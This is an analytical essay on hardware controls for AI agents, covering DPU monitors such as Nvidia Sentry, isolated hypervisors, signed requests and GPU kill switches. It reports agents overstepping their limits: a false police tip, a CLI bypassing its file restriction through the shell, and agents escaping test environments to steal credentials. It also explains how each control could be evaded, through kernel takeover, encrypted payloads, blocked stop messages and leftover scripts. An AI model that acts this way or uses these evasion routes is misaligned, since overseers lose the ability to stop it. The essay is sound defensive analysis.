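An agent often uses a customer file mainly by putting it in the model's prompt. If the model runs in a provider's data centre, the prompt has to pass through the network buffer, where the CUSTOMER rule blocks it before it reaches the model. The firm therefore has to exempt traffic to the provider, but the tag is lost when the prompt leaves the machine. The reply arrives as new data from the network, and the processor can't determine whether it contains the customer's address, a paraphrase of a complaint or nothing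 from the file.

Running the model on a local accelerator would not solve the problem, even if the accelerator carried tags on every number. Language models combine information from different parts of a prompt through a step called attention. For each position in the text, the model calculates a weighted sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

in which each v comes from one of the tokens so far. In the standard design, all the weights a are positive, although many are tiny. If one of those tokens belongs to the customer's name, the rule for arithmetic puts the CUSTOMER tag on the whole sum. The reply comes after the prompt, so every token of it gets the tag, even if the reply is an order for printer paper.

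The firm could leave model output untagged and accept that data will leak through it. Or it could tag everything the model writes after reading a customer file, which blocks all outside messages containing the model's text. For those messages, tagging every word of memory leads to the same decisions as the two-state rule, which needs one bit per agent.

Tags are still more precise when the data does not go through the model. For example, an agent might write a script that exports a customer database, without reading any of the records itself. The tags would follow the records through the script, and the monitor would block the upload but still let the agent send other messages. A firm could let its agents process customer data only through scripts, but many tasks, such as answering complaints, require the model to read the text.

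### The case for stopping violations in the processor

In September 2026, Turner described Dover founder Jothy Rosenberg's case for this kind of hardware. Processors execute whatever instructions they receive and cannot detect an attack. Firms try to protect them with more software, which is also complex and flawed. Rosenberg wants the processor to enforce security rules as each instruction runs, before any damage occurs. The argument has become more urgent as processors control more vehicles and industrial machines, where a successful attack can cause physical harm.

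Rosenberg has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Dover's product does this, but the problem is real. Turner cites a 2026 Verizon report in which attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, and firms fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025. Hardware that blocks an exploit protects a machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. But the 31% is an upper limit on what such hardware could have prevented at the point of entry, because many software flaws don't involve memory errors or forbidden jumps.

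The argument is weaker for AI agents, because their actions can do harm without breaking any rule about memory or control flow. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, a browser filled in and submitted a form normally. When Gemini CLI wrote a file outside its permitted folder, the shell made a normal request to the kernel. A payment tool that sends 9,000 dollars instead of 900 runs the same instructions with a different number. A processor that enforced memory and control-flow rules perfectly would let all of these actions through. CoreGuard's programmable policies could in principle cover more, but they would face the same problems of lost tags and missing context.

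The hardware does help when an agent attacks the software that confines it. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (2026) describes a test that used a flaw Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. The security firm Calif had used another Claude model to write an exploit for it that gave a remote attacker full control of the machine. The exploit overwrote return addresses, which mark where the program continues after a subroutine.

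Many Intel processors have a shadow stack, a protected second copy of these addresses. If the two copies differ when a subroutine ends, the processor raises an error. Intel wrote experimental changes to the FreeBSD kernel to use this feature and ran the exploit on a Core Ultra Series 3 chip. The exploit worked with the protection off, but with it on, the kernel halted at the first altered address.

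The test compared the same exploit on the same kernel, so there is little doubt that the shadow stack stopped it. However, the test covered only one exploit, and Intel had to change the kernel first because the operating system must turn on the chip's protection. Halting the kernel also stops everything on the machine, so it is closer to a kill switch than to a way of blocking one action. Even so, a firm whose monitor runs in the kernel has good reason to use a shadow stack.

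### What current processors already check

Mainstream processors already stop several kinds of instruction before they take effect:

| Check | Where it is available | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Memory permissions | Intel, AMD and Arm | Reading another program's memory, or running data as code |
| Shadow stack | Recent Intel and AMD chips | Returning to an address that an attacker has altered |
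| Pointer authentication | Many Arm chips | Using a return address or other pointer without a valid signature |
| Jump-target checks | Recent Intel and Arm chips | Jumping into the middle of a routine |
| Memory tagging | Some Arm phone and server chips | Many uses of a pointer outside its own block of memory |

Arm's memory tagging resembles the PUMP, but it is meant to catch pointer errors. It gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 labels and puts a matching label in pointers to that block. If a program uses the wrong pointer, the labels differ about 15 times out of 16, and the processor can raise an error. The label belongs to the memory location, so it doesn't follow a customer's balance when a program copies the balance elsewhere. Intel and AMD announced a similar scheme for their processors in October 2025.

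### What a mainstream core would have to add

To enforce the CUSTOMER rule, a core would need tags that move with the data. A single bit for each 64-bit word adds 1.6% to memory, or eight gigabytes on a server with 512. One bit could mark a word as customer data but couldn't identify the customer. The PUMP's 64-bit tags would take up another 512 gigabytes, although the processor would rarely have to transfer most of it.

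The core would also have to check each instruction against a rule before retiring it, at a rate of several instructions per cycle, and cancel those that fail. Cores can already cancel instructions, but designers would have to add the rule cache, the protected mode for the policy software, and the wider registers and caches. Caches shared between cores would have to keep each tag together with its data, so that a core never reads a new value with an old tag.

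Most of the remaining work is outside the core. Operating systems would have to store tags with files and restore them when a program reads the files. Disks, network cards and accelerators that write directly to memory would need to supply tags, or the processor would have to assign a default tag to everything they write. The firm would still have to decide which files contain customer data and which programs may release it.

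A much smaller change uses existing memory permissions and needs no new processor. The permissions stop every program except the monitor from writing to the network card's control registers, so no other code on the CPU can make the card send anything. The monitor can no longer follow a balance through a script, but it can check each message as a whole, and it has far longer than 32 nanoseconds to do so.

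## A monitor on the machine's path to the network and devices

A monitor that controls the network card can let the agent compute freely and check only what leaves the machine. The same approach works for every other device that connects the machine to the outside. The monitor can run on a separate chip instead of on the CPU.

### Taking the devices away from the agent

Memory permissions don't restrict the network card. If a driver gives the card the wrong address, the card may send out a customer list instead of the approved request. The monitor prevents this by setting the IOMMU's tables so that the card can read only one small area of memory, the outgoing buffer. The monitor also makes itself the only program that can write to that buffer.

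The monitor has to copy a request into that buffer before checking it. If it checked the original, the agent could change $900 to $9,000 after the check but before the card read the amount. The monitor could instead take away the agent's permission to write to the original, but permissions apply to whole pages of memory, usually four kilobytes. The IOMMU may also keep using an old permission until software clears it from a cache, which Linux can delay for several milliseconds to save time.

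Some devices can exchange data without going through the IOMMU. A GPU and a network card behind the same switch chip often can, and AI servers use such transfers for speed. If the agent can run programs on the GPU, the firm has to turn these transfers off or route them through the IOMMU. It also has to find every other way data can leave the machine, such as USB ports, Wi-Fi and the small controller, often with its own network port, that lets administrators restart a server remotely.

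In a warehouse robot, only the monitor would control the adapter that connects the computer to the motors. The agent would send each command to the monitor, which would check the commanded speed against a limit before passing the command on.

An attacker who takes over the kernel or the hypervisor can still rewrite the IOMMU's tables and give the devices back to the agent. This is the main reason to move the monitor to a separate chip.

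### Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry

Nvidia sells a system of this kind. It introduced the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, citing AI companies' reports of agents that had broken out of their test environments (NVIDIA, 2026). On 21 October it announced a fuller version, the OpenShell Reference Architecture. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes its three parts: Vera Rubin systems run the model, Vera CPUs run the agent software and its tools, and BlueField-4 DPUs run a monitor called Sentry.

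OpenShell confines the agent on the CPU. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the kernel limits which files and network addresses the agent can use, and the same limits apply to code the agent writes and programs it starts. Gemini CLI avoided the check on its file tool by using the shell, but OpenShell would apply the same limits to both. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests. If it can interpret a web service's format, it can allow the agent to read from the service but not write to it, which would have prevented the false police tip.

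The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys for outside services and adds them to a request only after it passes the checks. A script that contacted the bank by another route would have no password or key to log in with.

A fourth component, the policy prover, checks the rules. The operator sets an upper limit on permissions, and the prover either proves that a policy stays within it or gives an example of an action that exceeds it. If the firm forbids its agents to issue refunds, and an employee connects them to a sales service that allows refunds, the prover could identify that permission before any agent tried to use it. The prover can find mistakes in the rules, but not in the software that enforces them.

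OpenShell still depends on the kernel of the agent's machine. An agent that exploited a flaw in the kernel could leave the sandbox and perhaps read the bank password from the supervisor's memory. Sentry is meant to keep working in that case because it runs on different hardware. According to WWT, a technology company that works with Nvidia, the BlueField-4 has a 64-core processor, 128 gigabytes of memory and an 800-gigabit network connection.

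### One payment through Sentry

Suppose the payment tool sends its request for 900 dollars from a Vera CPU. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the DPU components that would handle the request.

The first is a proxy called DOCA Tower, which Nvidia built on the open-source program Envoy. When the payment tool opens an encrypted connection to the bank, the proxy answers in the bank's place. It decrypts the request, checks it and sends it to the bank over a second encrypted connection. The tool has to accept the proxy's certificate, which the firm can usually arrange. Some programs accept only the bank's own certificate, so their connections fail. If the firm lets those connections through without decrypting them, Sentry can't read the payment amount.

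The agent could also encrypt the contents separately before sending them, so the proxy could not read them. A payment request has a known format, so a rule can refuse anything else. But for file uploads, the firm would have to either block unreadable files or accept that some may contain customer data.

Next, the proxy checks the request against rules written for Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine. If the proxy supplies the decoded fields, the firm's rule could look like this:

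```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.host == "api.bank.example"
    input.path == "/transfers"
    input.amount <= 1000
    input.payee in data.suppliers
}
```

The rule refuses any request that doesn't meet all four conditions. It has no memory of earlier requests, so it would allow ten payments of 900 dollars in a row. Enforcing a daily limit would require another program to track the total and supply it to the rule.

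The third component, DOCA Argus, reads the host's memory to identify the program that sent the request. NVIDIA explains that Argus recognises the host's version of Linux and uses a map of that version to find the kernel's records of running processes. It then compares the programs' fingerprints with those the firm expects. A rule can therefore require payments to come from the approved payment tool, not from a script.

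According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus reads only the kernel's own data structures, so it can't look up the user's original instruction in the agent's memory. An attacker who controls the kernel may also be able to falsify those structures, a weakness Jain and colleagues found in similar tools. A script might then pass for the payment tool, but it still couldn't send 9,000 dollars under the rule above, because the proxy reads the amount from the request and not from the host's memory.

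Finally, a classifier can look for behaviour that doesn't fit the agent's purpose. It can run inline, where the request waits for the result, or out of band, where it examines traffic without delaying it. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the payment. If a rule fails, the proxy can refuse it, and Sentry can also quarantine the agent by cutting off its access.

Much of this enforcement is probably ordinary software running on the DPU, although Nvidia describes it as "in silicon". At 800 gigabits a second, the card can receive about 67 million full-size packets a second, which leaves each of its 64 cores about a microsecond per packet. Dedicated circuits can compare addresses that fast, but reading and judging whole requests takes longer. When Tetrate, which sells Envoy-based software, moved Envoy's encryption to dedicated hardware on the older BlueField-3, the rules for web requests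 still ran on the card's general-purpose cores.

### What Sentry refuses and what it contains afterwards

Only some of these checks can stop the payment. The others can stop what the agent does next.

| Check | What it uses | Effect on a forbidden payment |
|---|---|---|
| Packet rules | Network addresses | Refuses it if the destination is forbidden |
| Proxy and policy rules | Payee, amount and other fields | Refuses it |
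| Memory inspection | The kernel's process records | Refuses it only if the policy rule waits for the result |
| Inline classifier | The readable request | Refuses it |
| Out-of-band classifier | The same request, which doesn't wait | Too late, but can raise an alert |
| Quarantine | An alert from another check | Too late if the request has left |

According to Help Net Security, Nvidia claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads* (Coutand, Ozery and colleagues, 2026) links this time to when a violation is detected, which may be later than when it happened.

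A quarantine that takes a few milliseconds is fast for a kill switch but too slow to stop a payment that has already passed the proxy. A ten-gigabit network card sends a short request in a few microseconds and a list of 1,000 customers, at one kilobyte each, in about 0.8 milliseconds. If the quarantine takes five milliseconds, it is too late to stop either. It would still limit the theft of a large database, since only about six megabytes can leave in that time.

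Sentry may be able to stop an action earlier because the DPU is also on the agent's path to the model, and the proxy inspects traffic in both directions. The model's reply contains the tool call, so if the proxy held back a reply with an instruction to delete a file, the harness would never receive the instruction. A monitor on the network path could therefore block a local action that never crosses the network. But it could check only what the reply contains. If the tool call runs an existing script, the proxy would also need information about what the script does.

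### Which traffic crosses the DPU

Nvidia says BlueField-4 is on the machine's only path to the model. That is easiest to arrange when the agent and the model run on separate machines, as in the reference architecture. If an agent ran on the CPU of the same server as the GPUs, its requests to the model might stay on the server's internal connections and never reach BlueField-4.

Other traffic takes several routes, which WWT and Nvidia describe in some detail:

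| Route | Does it cross the BlueField-4? | What the DPU can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet to outside services, or to agents in other racks | Yes | Inspect and refuse requests |
| Files on network storage | Yes, if the firm sets it up | Check each request to open, read or write a file |
| Ethernet between GPUs in different machines | No; it uses other network cards | Set the rules that those cards enforce |
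| InfiniBand, another network for connecting GPUs | No | Learn some facts about the traffic from host memory |
| NVLink, between GPUs in one rack | No | Nothing directly |
| Local disks, USB devices and programs on the same CPU | No | Detect some suspicious activity from host memory |

NVIDIA states that its Astra design lets the DPU control all network traffic to and from the machine, including Ethernet traffic between GPUs. The DPU programs the other network cards over dedicated connections, and the host can't change their settings. This stops an agent from contacting a forbidden machine over the Ethernet network between GPUs. However, that traffic doesn't pass through the proxy, so the proxy can't enforce rules about the contents of messages.

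The DPU can also cover file deletions, which don't pass through an ordinary network card. A machine with no disk of its own can use one that the DPU imitates. The host's software treats it as a local drive, but each request goes to the DPU, which passes it on to network storage. If the DPU imitates a plain disk, it receives requests to write numbered blocks, and a deletion looks much like any other write. DOCA Vault, Nvidia's monitor for files, instead uses an interface that names the file and the operation. It can combine this with information from Argus about which program made the request, and reject the request before the file changes.

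Vault can't control what happens to a file's contents after an approved program reads them, so the firm still has to check the outgoing traffic. WWT recommends that firms test Vault's controls in a non-production environment, which suggests that these controls are less mature than the network rules.

Even if all traffic crosses a DPU, the rules may allow connections to a machine that provides another way out. In the Hugging Face break-in, that machine was the package service. A DPU on the agents' own machine would probably have let them connect to it, so the package service would have needed its own monitor.

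A single DPU may serve many agents. Coutand and colleagues give a capacity of more than 11,000 agent environments per rack. Sentry therefore has to attribute each request to the right environment. Otherwise, a quarantine could stop hundreds of harmless agents along with the one that broke a rule. Sentry gets part of this information from Argus, so an attacker who can falsify the kernel's records might direct the quarantine at another agent.

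### What outsiders have tested

Nobody independent of Nvidia appears to have published a test of how many attacks Sentry stops or how many harmless actions it blocks. The available measurements concern speed. Coutand and colleagues report that CoreWeave, a cloud company, found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 processor. Tetrate measured Envoy's speed on an older card.

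Help Net Security reports that the architecture is available now and that the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it, which is weaker evidence than deployment would be. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) welcomes the familiar components but judges the cost and management effort considerable. Both matter for a small firm with one payment agent, which could run OpenShell on an ordinary computer but would need different hardware for Sentry.

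Nvidia also has a commercial interest in putting security on its own chips. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's scale-in play* (2026), which draws on an interview with an Nvidia executive, notes that the approach gives the company a larger role in how AI data centres operate. It also lists OpenShell as version 0.1.0, a number developers usually give to early software. The basic design is still sound and doesn't depend on Nvidia. Proxies that open encrypted traffic and firewalls on separate hardware have existed for years. The newer and less proven parts are the classifier and the attempt to work out from the contents of memory which agent sent a request.

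### Guillotine's separate cores

A DPU protects an ordinary server, but the server's CPU can still use some devices directly. In *Guillotine*, James Mickens and colleagues (2025) propose redesigning the server. They assume that the model itself may be hostile and may study the machine for ways to escape.

A hypervisor normally runs on the same cores as the virtual machines it confines. They share caches, so a virtual machine can sometimes detect what the hypervisor is doing by timing its own memory accesses. Guillotine gives the hypervisor its own cores and memory. The model runs on other cores, which have no connection to the hypervisor's memory or to any device.

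The hypervisor can read the model's memory and pause its cores, but the model can do neither to the hypervisor. To send something out, the model writes a request to a shared area of memory and signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor checks the request and, if it approves, operates the device itself. If the agent's tools ran on the model's cores, the 900-dollar payment would have to take this route too. But the hypervisor would still be able to read only encrypted bytes unless the designer moved the encryption to the hypervisor's side.

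The design also lets the hypervisor lock the model's program code so that the model can't change it or add new machine instructions. This would help against many attacks, but the agent could still run new scripts, because a Python script, for example, is data that an existing program reads and carries out. Tools that compile new programs would have to run on another machine with its own monitor.

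Guillotine needs several changes to the hardware:

- two groups of cores that share no caches;
- a one-way connection through which the hypervisor can inspect the model's memory;
- a way for the hypervisor to pause the model's cores and lock their code;
- devices that connect only to the hypervisor's side.

The designers also want physical fail-safes, such as switches that disconnect the network cables, in case the hypervisor fails. The paper is a proposal and reports no finished machine or speed measurements. A design this different from current servers would probably take a chipmaker years to bring to market.

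A server with a BlueField-4 DPU partly resembles Guillotine. The DPU has its own cores and memory, can read the host's memory and handles much of the host's outside traffic. But it isn't designed to pause the host's cores one at a time or lock the host's code, and the host may have devices other than the DPU. A firm could get closer to Guillotine by buying servers without local disks, wireless cards or usable USB ports, and by connecting the management controller to a network that the agent can't reach.

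### Requests that only a hardware module can sign

Nvidia's system and Guillotine try to close every route out of the machine. Another approach leaves the routes open but makes a request useless unless a small, trusted hardware module has approved it. The module holds a secret signing key. For example, a bank rejects any payment request without a valid signature from that key.

S. Das proposes a version of this idea in a 2026 internet draft. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless someone renews it. Das's draft is an informal, individual submission, and no bank or equipment maker has to follow it.

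A signed payment could work like this:

1. The payment tool sends the module the payee, the amount and any approval that the rules require.
2. The module checks the payee against the supplier list and the amount against the 1,000-dollar limit.
3. If the payment passes, the module adds the bank's name, a serial number and an expiry time, and signs the whole message.
4. The bank checks the signature, confirms that it hasn't seen the serial number before and that the request hasn't expired, and books exactly the payment in the message.

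The signature has to cover all of these details. If it covered only the word "approved", the agent could attach it to a payment of $9,000. If it left out the serial number, the agent could send the same approved payment ten times. The module also has to apply the rules itself. Many existing modules keep a thief from copying the key, but they sign whatever the host sends them, so an agent can still use it.

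Payment systems already use parts of this design. When a customer pays with a chip card, the card computes a code that depends on the amount and a counter, and the issuer can check the code. For many online payments, European law requires an authentication code tied to the amount and the payee. Banks can therefore check individual payments this way on a large scale, but these systems lack a module that enforces a firm's own rules for its agents.

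A motor controller could likewise reject unsigned commands, though the messages are shorter and more frequent. A common digital signature takes 64 bytes, while a message on a traditional vehicle network carries at most eight. Carmakers can instead use short codes based on a shared secret. With a 24-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 17 million attempts, so the controller should stop accepting commands after a few failures. Anyone with the shared secret can create valid codes, so the module and the controller must both protect it.

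Requiring signed payments also blocks routes that a monitor on one machine would miss. The agent might steal the bank password and use it from a rented server, or leave a script that runs a week later. Neither the server nor the script would have the signing key, so the bank would reject the payment. The bank's signature check becomes the commit point, regardless of which network card sent the request.

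However, the design works only where the recipient checks signatures and rejects anything without a valid one. A small firm can't make its bank do this, so it has to find one that does. The Philadelphia police website accepts tips from the public, so it can't reject all unsigned messages. And an agent that exploits a flaw in a website, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal, may bypass the signature check.

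Signatures don't prevent leaks. If an agent sends the customer list to a thief, the thief's server will accept it unsigned, so the firm has to stop the message on its own side.

### How the three designs compare

The designs draw the boundary in different places, so complete mediation means something different for each.

| | DPU with Sentry | Guillotine | Signed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it mediates | Traffic that the firm routes through the DPU | Everything that leaves the model's cores | All requests to recipients that require signatures, from any machine |
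| Changes needed | Servers with a DPU, certificates for the proxy and no other routes out | New processors and servers | A module at the firm and new checks at each recipient |
| What exists | A product without published independent tests | A proposal | Similar checks in card payments, and an informal draft for agents |
| Typical gap | Local devices, or an approved service that leads elsewhere | Tools that run on other machines | Leaks, and recipients that accept unsigned requests |

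The proxy, the hypervisor and the signing module can't detect a harmful request that follows the rules. If a fraudster persuaded an employee to add a false supplier to the list, all three would allow a payment to that supplier. They also can't undo the effect of a permitted message on the person who reads it.

A DPU and a signing module each cover the other's main gap. The proxy on the DPU already has the decrypted payment request, so it can pass the payee and amount to the module for signing. The bank then rejects payments that bypassed the DPU, since they lack a signature, while the DPU blocks leaks to servers that don't require one. The firm should keep the module's rules separate from the proxy's, so that a single error doesn't automatically get a payment past both.

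## Switching off the accelerator that runs the model

The proxy and the signing module check payments one at a time. A kill switch in the accelerator would stop the model that requests them. The switch wouldn't have to read the payee or the amount, so it would work even if the payment requests were encrypted.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists the ability to interrupt an agent as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

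### What keeps running when the model stops

Whatever the agent has already set in motion runs outside the accelerator:

| What the agent has started | Effect of stopping the accelerator | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment request that has reached the bank | None | The bank, if it hasn't accepted the order |
| A tool call that the harness has received | None | Stopping the harness or holding its traffic |
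| A script running on the CPU | None, unless the script needs the model | Ending the process |
| A job scheduled for next week | None | Deleting the job or revoking its password |
| A tool call that the model is still writing | The call never reaches the harness complete | The switch itself |

Suppose an agent starts a script that pays 900 dollars to each of 500 accounts, one account per minute. Switching off the accelerator after ten payments does not stop the other 490, which total 441,000 dollars. The harness may also treat the missing reply as an ordinary outage and send the conversation to another server.

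A kill switch is more useful against a long attack in which the model has to choose each step. OpenAI's agents took 26 minutes to obtain Hugging Face's credentials. Stopping the model early in that period would probably have prevented the later steps, unless a script was already carrying them out.

### A switch that waits for an authenticated message

Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton senior thesis, describes a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted monitor outside the chip sends the right message. It works roughly like this:

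1. The monitor decides that the model has to stop and prepares a 64-byte message. It encrypts the message and adds an authentication code, using a secret key that the GPU also holds.
2. The message enters the GPU as data. The circuit watches data on its way from the cache to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe.
3. The circuit checks the code with its own copy of the key and ignores the message if the code is wrong.
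4. It also checks a counter, and rejects any message that it has accepted before.
5. If both checks pass, it disables or throttles the GPU's computation.

The switch is a toggle, so without the counter, an attacker could record the message that turned the GPU off and resend it to turn the GPU back on.

Forzani wrote the circuit in RTL, a description detailed enough to simulate cycle by cycle, and added it to two open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests, the switch authenticated messages correctly, rejected repeated ones and toggled as intended. Authentication took about 1,376 cycles, which is 0.9 microseconds if the GPU runs at 1.5 gigahertz. If the model takes two milliseconds to generate each token, the GPU would usually stop before finishing the next one. The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

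The switch can therefore be fast and add little overhead, but it has no effect until the outside monitor triggers it. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the decision to trigger it could take about two billion times as long as the authentication.

The message also has to reach the GPU. Software on the host normally controls what data gets there, so an agent that had taken over the host could discard the message. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary sentences. The bytes were encoded in a language model's numerical representation of the sentences' meaning, so only a full run of a model could recover them. But a test for statistically unusual text could pick out the sentences, and the program that decoded them ran differently from normal use of the model. An attacker who knew what to look for could probably still block the message. A separate wire from the monitor to the chip would be harder to block,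 but would require changing the circuit board.

The design exists only in simulation, on GPUs much simpler than those in data centres. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) models an Nvidia A100 whose main cache has 40 banks. On such a chip, the circuit might have to monitor 40 streams of data at once.

### Slowing the model instead

A full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip, so the Princeton researchers looked for a milder response. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) designed a circuit that limits how much of a GPU's fast local memory its cores can reach at once. Ma and Forzani added three controls on the main cache and simulated all four. At the strongest settings, the controls reduced the model's speed by 63% to 80%. Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells.

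The controls switch within one cycle, but the three that slow prompt reading took about 5,000 to 80,000 cycles to reach full effect. At the A100's 1.41 gigahertz, 80,000 cycles is 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which is apparently a unit error.

Slowing the model delays a payment but doesn't stop it. With an 80% cut in speed, a fifty-token payment call takes half a second instead of a tenth. In a long attack, the delay could give staff time to investigate. If running the model took up half of a 26-minute attack, the same cut would stretch the attack to 78 minutes.

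Adding delay to the cache slowed writing replies by 80% but reading prompts by only 3%. An agent both reads long prompts and writes replies, so the operator would need more than one control.

### A chip that stops unless it has permission

A chip can instead be designed to run only while it keeps receiving signed permission, so that it stops without a stop signal when the permission runs out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that this is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because its owner can block any stop signal. An agent that controlled the host could also block the signal.

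In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across an accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data in the right direction. To keep working, a block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, so restarting doesn't get around the limit.

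Unlike Forzani's switch, which stores a secret key, each block needs only a public key to check signatures, so an attacker who examines the chip finds no secret that could forge a licence. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

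Petrie has published a design, not a working chip, and its main purpose is to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips. For stopping an agent, the main question is how long a permission lasts. If the authoriser decides to stop the chip just after issuing a permission, the chip can use all of it:

| Permission lasts | Longest delay before the chip stops | Tokens one conversation could produce | Licences per second for 1,000 chips |
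|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 second | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| One minute | 60 seconds | 30,000 | 17,000 |
| One day | 86,400 seconds | 43 million | 12 |

The table is based on two milliseconds per token and 1,000 blocks per chip, with a separate licence for each block. Even the one-second permission is long enough for the model to generate ten payment calls of fifty tokens each.

The delays are longer if unused permission carries over. In Petrie's design, a new licence adds to whatever allowance is left, so a chip that renews a one-minute licence ten seconds early can then run for 70 seconds. The allowance is also measured in operations, not seconds, so one that lasts a day at full speed lasts ten days at a tenth of that speed. A fixed expiry time would prevent both, but the chip would need a clock that an attacker can't slow down or reset.

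Short permissions also make the chip depend on its connection to the authoriser. With one-second permissions, any network failure longer than a second stops the chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so the owner has time to restore a broken connection. That is reasonable for disabling a stolen chip but far too slow for stopping a misbehaving agent. Inside a data centre with its own authoriser, permissions of about a minute might be a workable compromise.

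### Permission that depends on safeguards

Petrie and colleagues propose a more flexible system than an off-switch. They would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything outside. The guarantee processor could require a current licence, or a firmware update every three months, and block the AI chip if the requirement was not met. A chip with an expired licence could instead be limited to a short list of permitted tasks, so that a missed renewal would not stop all work.

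The proposal is mainly meant to help countries verify agreements about AI development, such as limits on the computing power used to train a model, but one of its rules would also be useful for agents. The guarantee processor could let a powerful model run only if specified safeguards were in place. A bank might require its payment agent's model to run only while a blocking monitor is active. The monitor would still have to judge each payment, but an attacker who switched the monitor off would also stop the agent.

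*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build the system. Putting it in the accelerator would be the most secure option but the slowest to deploy. The paper estimates that chips with the new hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A modified network card could arrive sooner, because a company other than the accelerator's manufacturer could make it. Changing the firmware of existing accelerators would be faster still, but an attacker with physical access might bypass the check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

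*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the technical feasibility of 20 mechanisms for controlling AI chips and places enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature.

### Melchior's specification

A 2026 proposal by Matias Chenu Melchior, published on the research archive Zenodo, combines a kill switch with expiring permission. The design adds a circuit that checks actions against set limits, counters that cap an agent's use of resources, and a filter that searches messages for up to 10,000 forbidden patterns. The system is supposed to handle 16,384 agents, check an action in under five nanoseconds and stop an agent in under a microsecond. An agent would also have to prove regularly that it was working normally, with time limits from 100 milliseconds to 60 seconds.

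These numbers are specifications. The proposal's summary mentions no simulation, prototype or manufactured chip, so it provides much weaker evidence than Forzani's tests.

Some of the numbers are still plausible. At 200 megahertz, five nanoseconds is one clock cycle, which is long enough for a circuit to compare an amount with a limit if the amount arrives as a number. Searching a 150-byte message takes longer, 750 nanoseconds if the circuit reads one byte per cycle. Stopping a circuit within a microsecond is also realistic. Even the shortest time limit, 100 milliseconds, is long enough for a model to write a fifty-token payment call.

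The summary also includes the claim that no software on the host can bypass the system. That would require complete mediation, which a fast circuit doesn't ensure.

### Other users and lost work

An accelerator often serves many customers at once. Ma and Forzani's simulations of a model writing replies use batches of 128 requests. Switching off an accelerator with that load to stop one agent would interrupt 127 other requests. Large models usually run across several accelerators, so switching off one can also stall the others.

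Throttling reduces this disruption only for some users. In the simulations, most graphics and scientific programs slowed down much less than the language model. But other customers' conversations with the model would slow down as much as the agent would.

How much work is lost depends on how the switch operates. If it only pauses computation, conversations stay in the accelerator's memory and can continue later. If it cuts the power, the model has to process every transcript again from the start, and a training run loses all progress since its last saved copy. With 10,000 accelerators and a copy saved every hour, that loss averages 5,000 accelerator-hours.

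Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. An agent that is moving customer records between databases might have deleted some from the old one before writing them to the new one. A monitor that blocks single actions can cause the same problem, but it leaves the model running, so the agent can try to repair the damage.

### False triggers

False alarms are more disruptive when the response is to switch off the accelerator. Suppose a provider has 1,000 accelerators with 128 conversations on each, and its monitor raises one false alarm per 10,000 hours of conversation. Pausing only the suspected conversations would interrupt about 13 an hour, while switching off the whole accelerator each time would interrupt about 1,600.

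An attacker might also trigger the switch on purpose. By planting text that makes an agent look dangerous, they could shut down a competitor's service without access to the secret key. If the accelerator's permission to run expires unless renewed, an attacker could do the same by cutting the connection to the authoriser.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects that kill switches create single points of failure. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that no outsider can disable, but the risk is real. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys in Petrie's design, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently. Petrie recommends backing up the keys in several places and requiring several parties to approve each licence. The objection is weaker when the chip's owner controls the switch, and Nvidia itself distinguishes hardware kill switches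 from optional software features that the user controls.

### An agent on many machines

As Axios points out, powerful AI systems run on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. A provider may have copies of the same model on thousands of accelerators, and an agent can continue on any of them if its harness still has the conversation. If a provider sends a stop message to 1,000 accelerators and each independently has a 99.9% chance of receiving it, the chance that all of them stop is about 37%.

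Expiring permission handles this better, because chips that miss a message stop anyway. But it works only on chips that require permission. An agent that has copied its model to older hardware, or can pay for a different model elsewhere, could carry on. Axios describes a similar licensing proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that says countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips.

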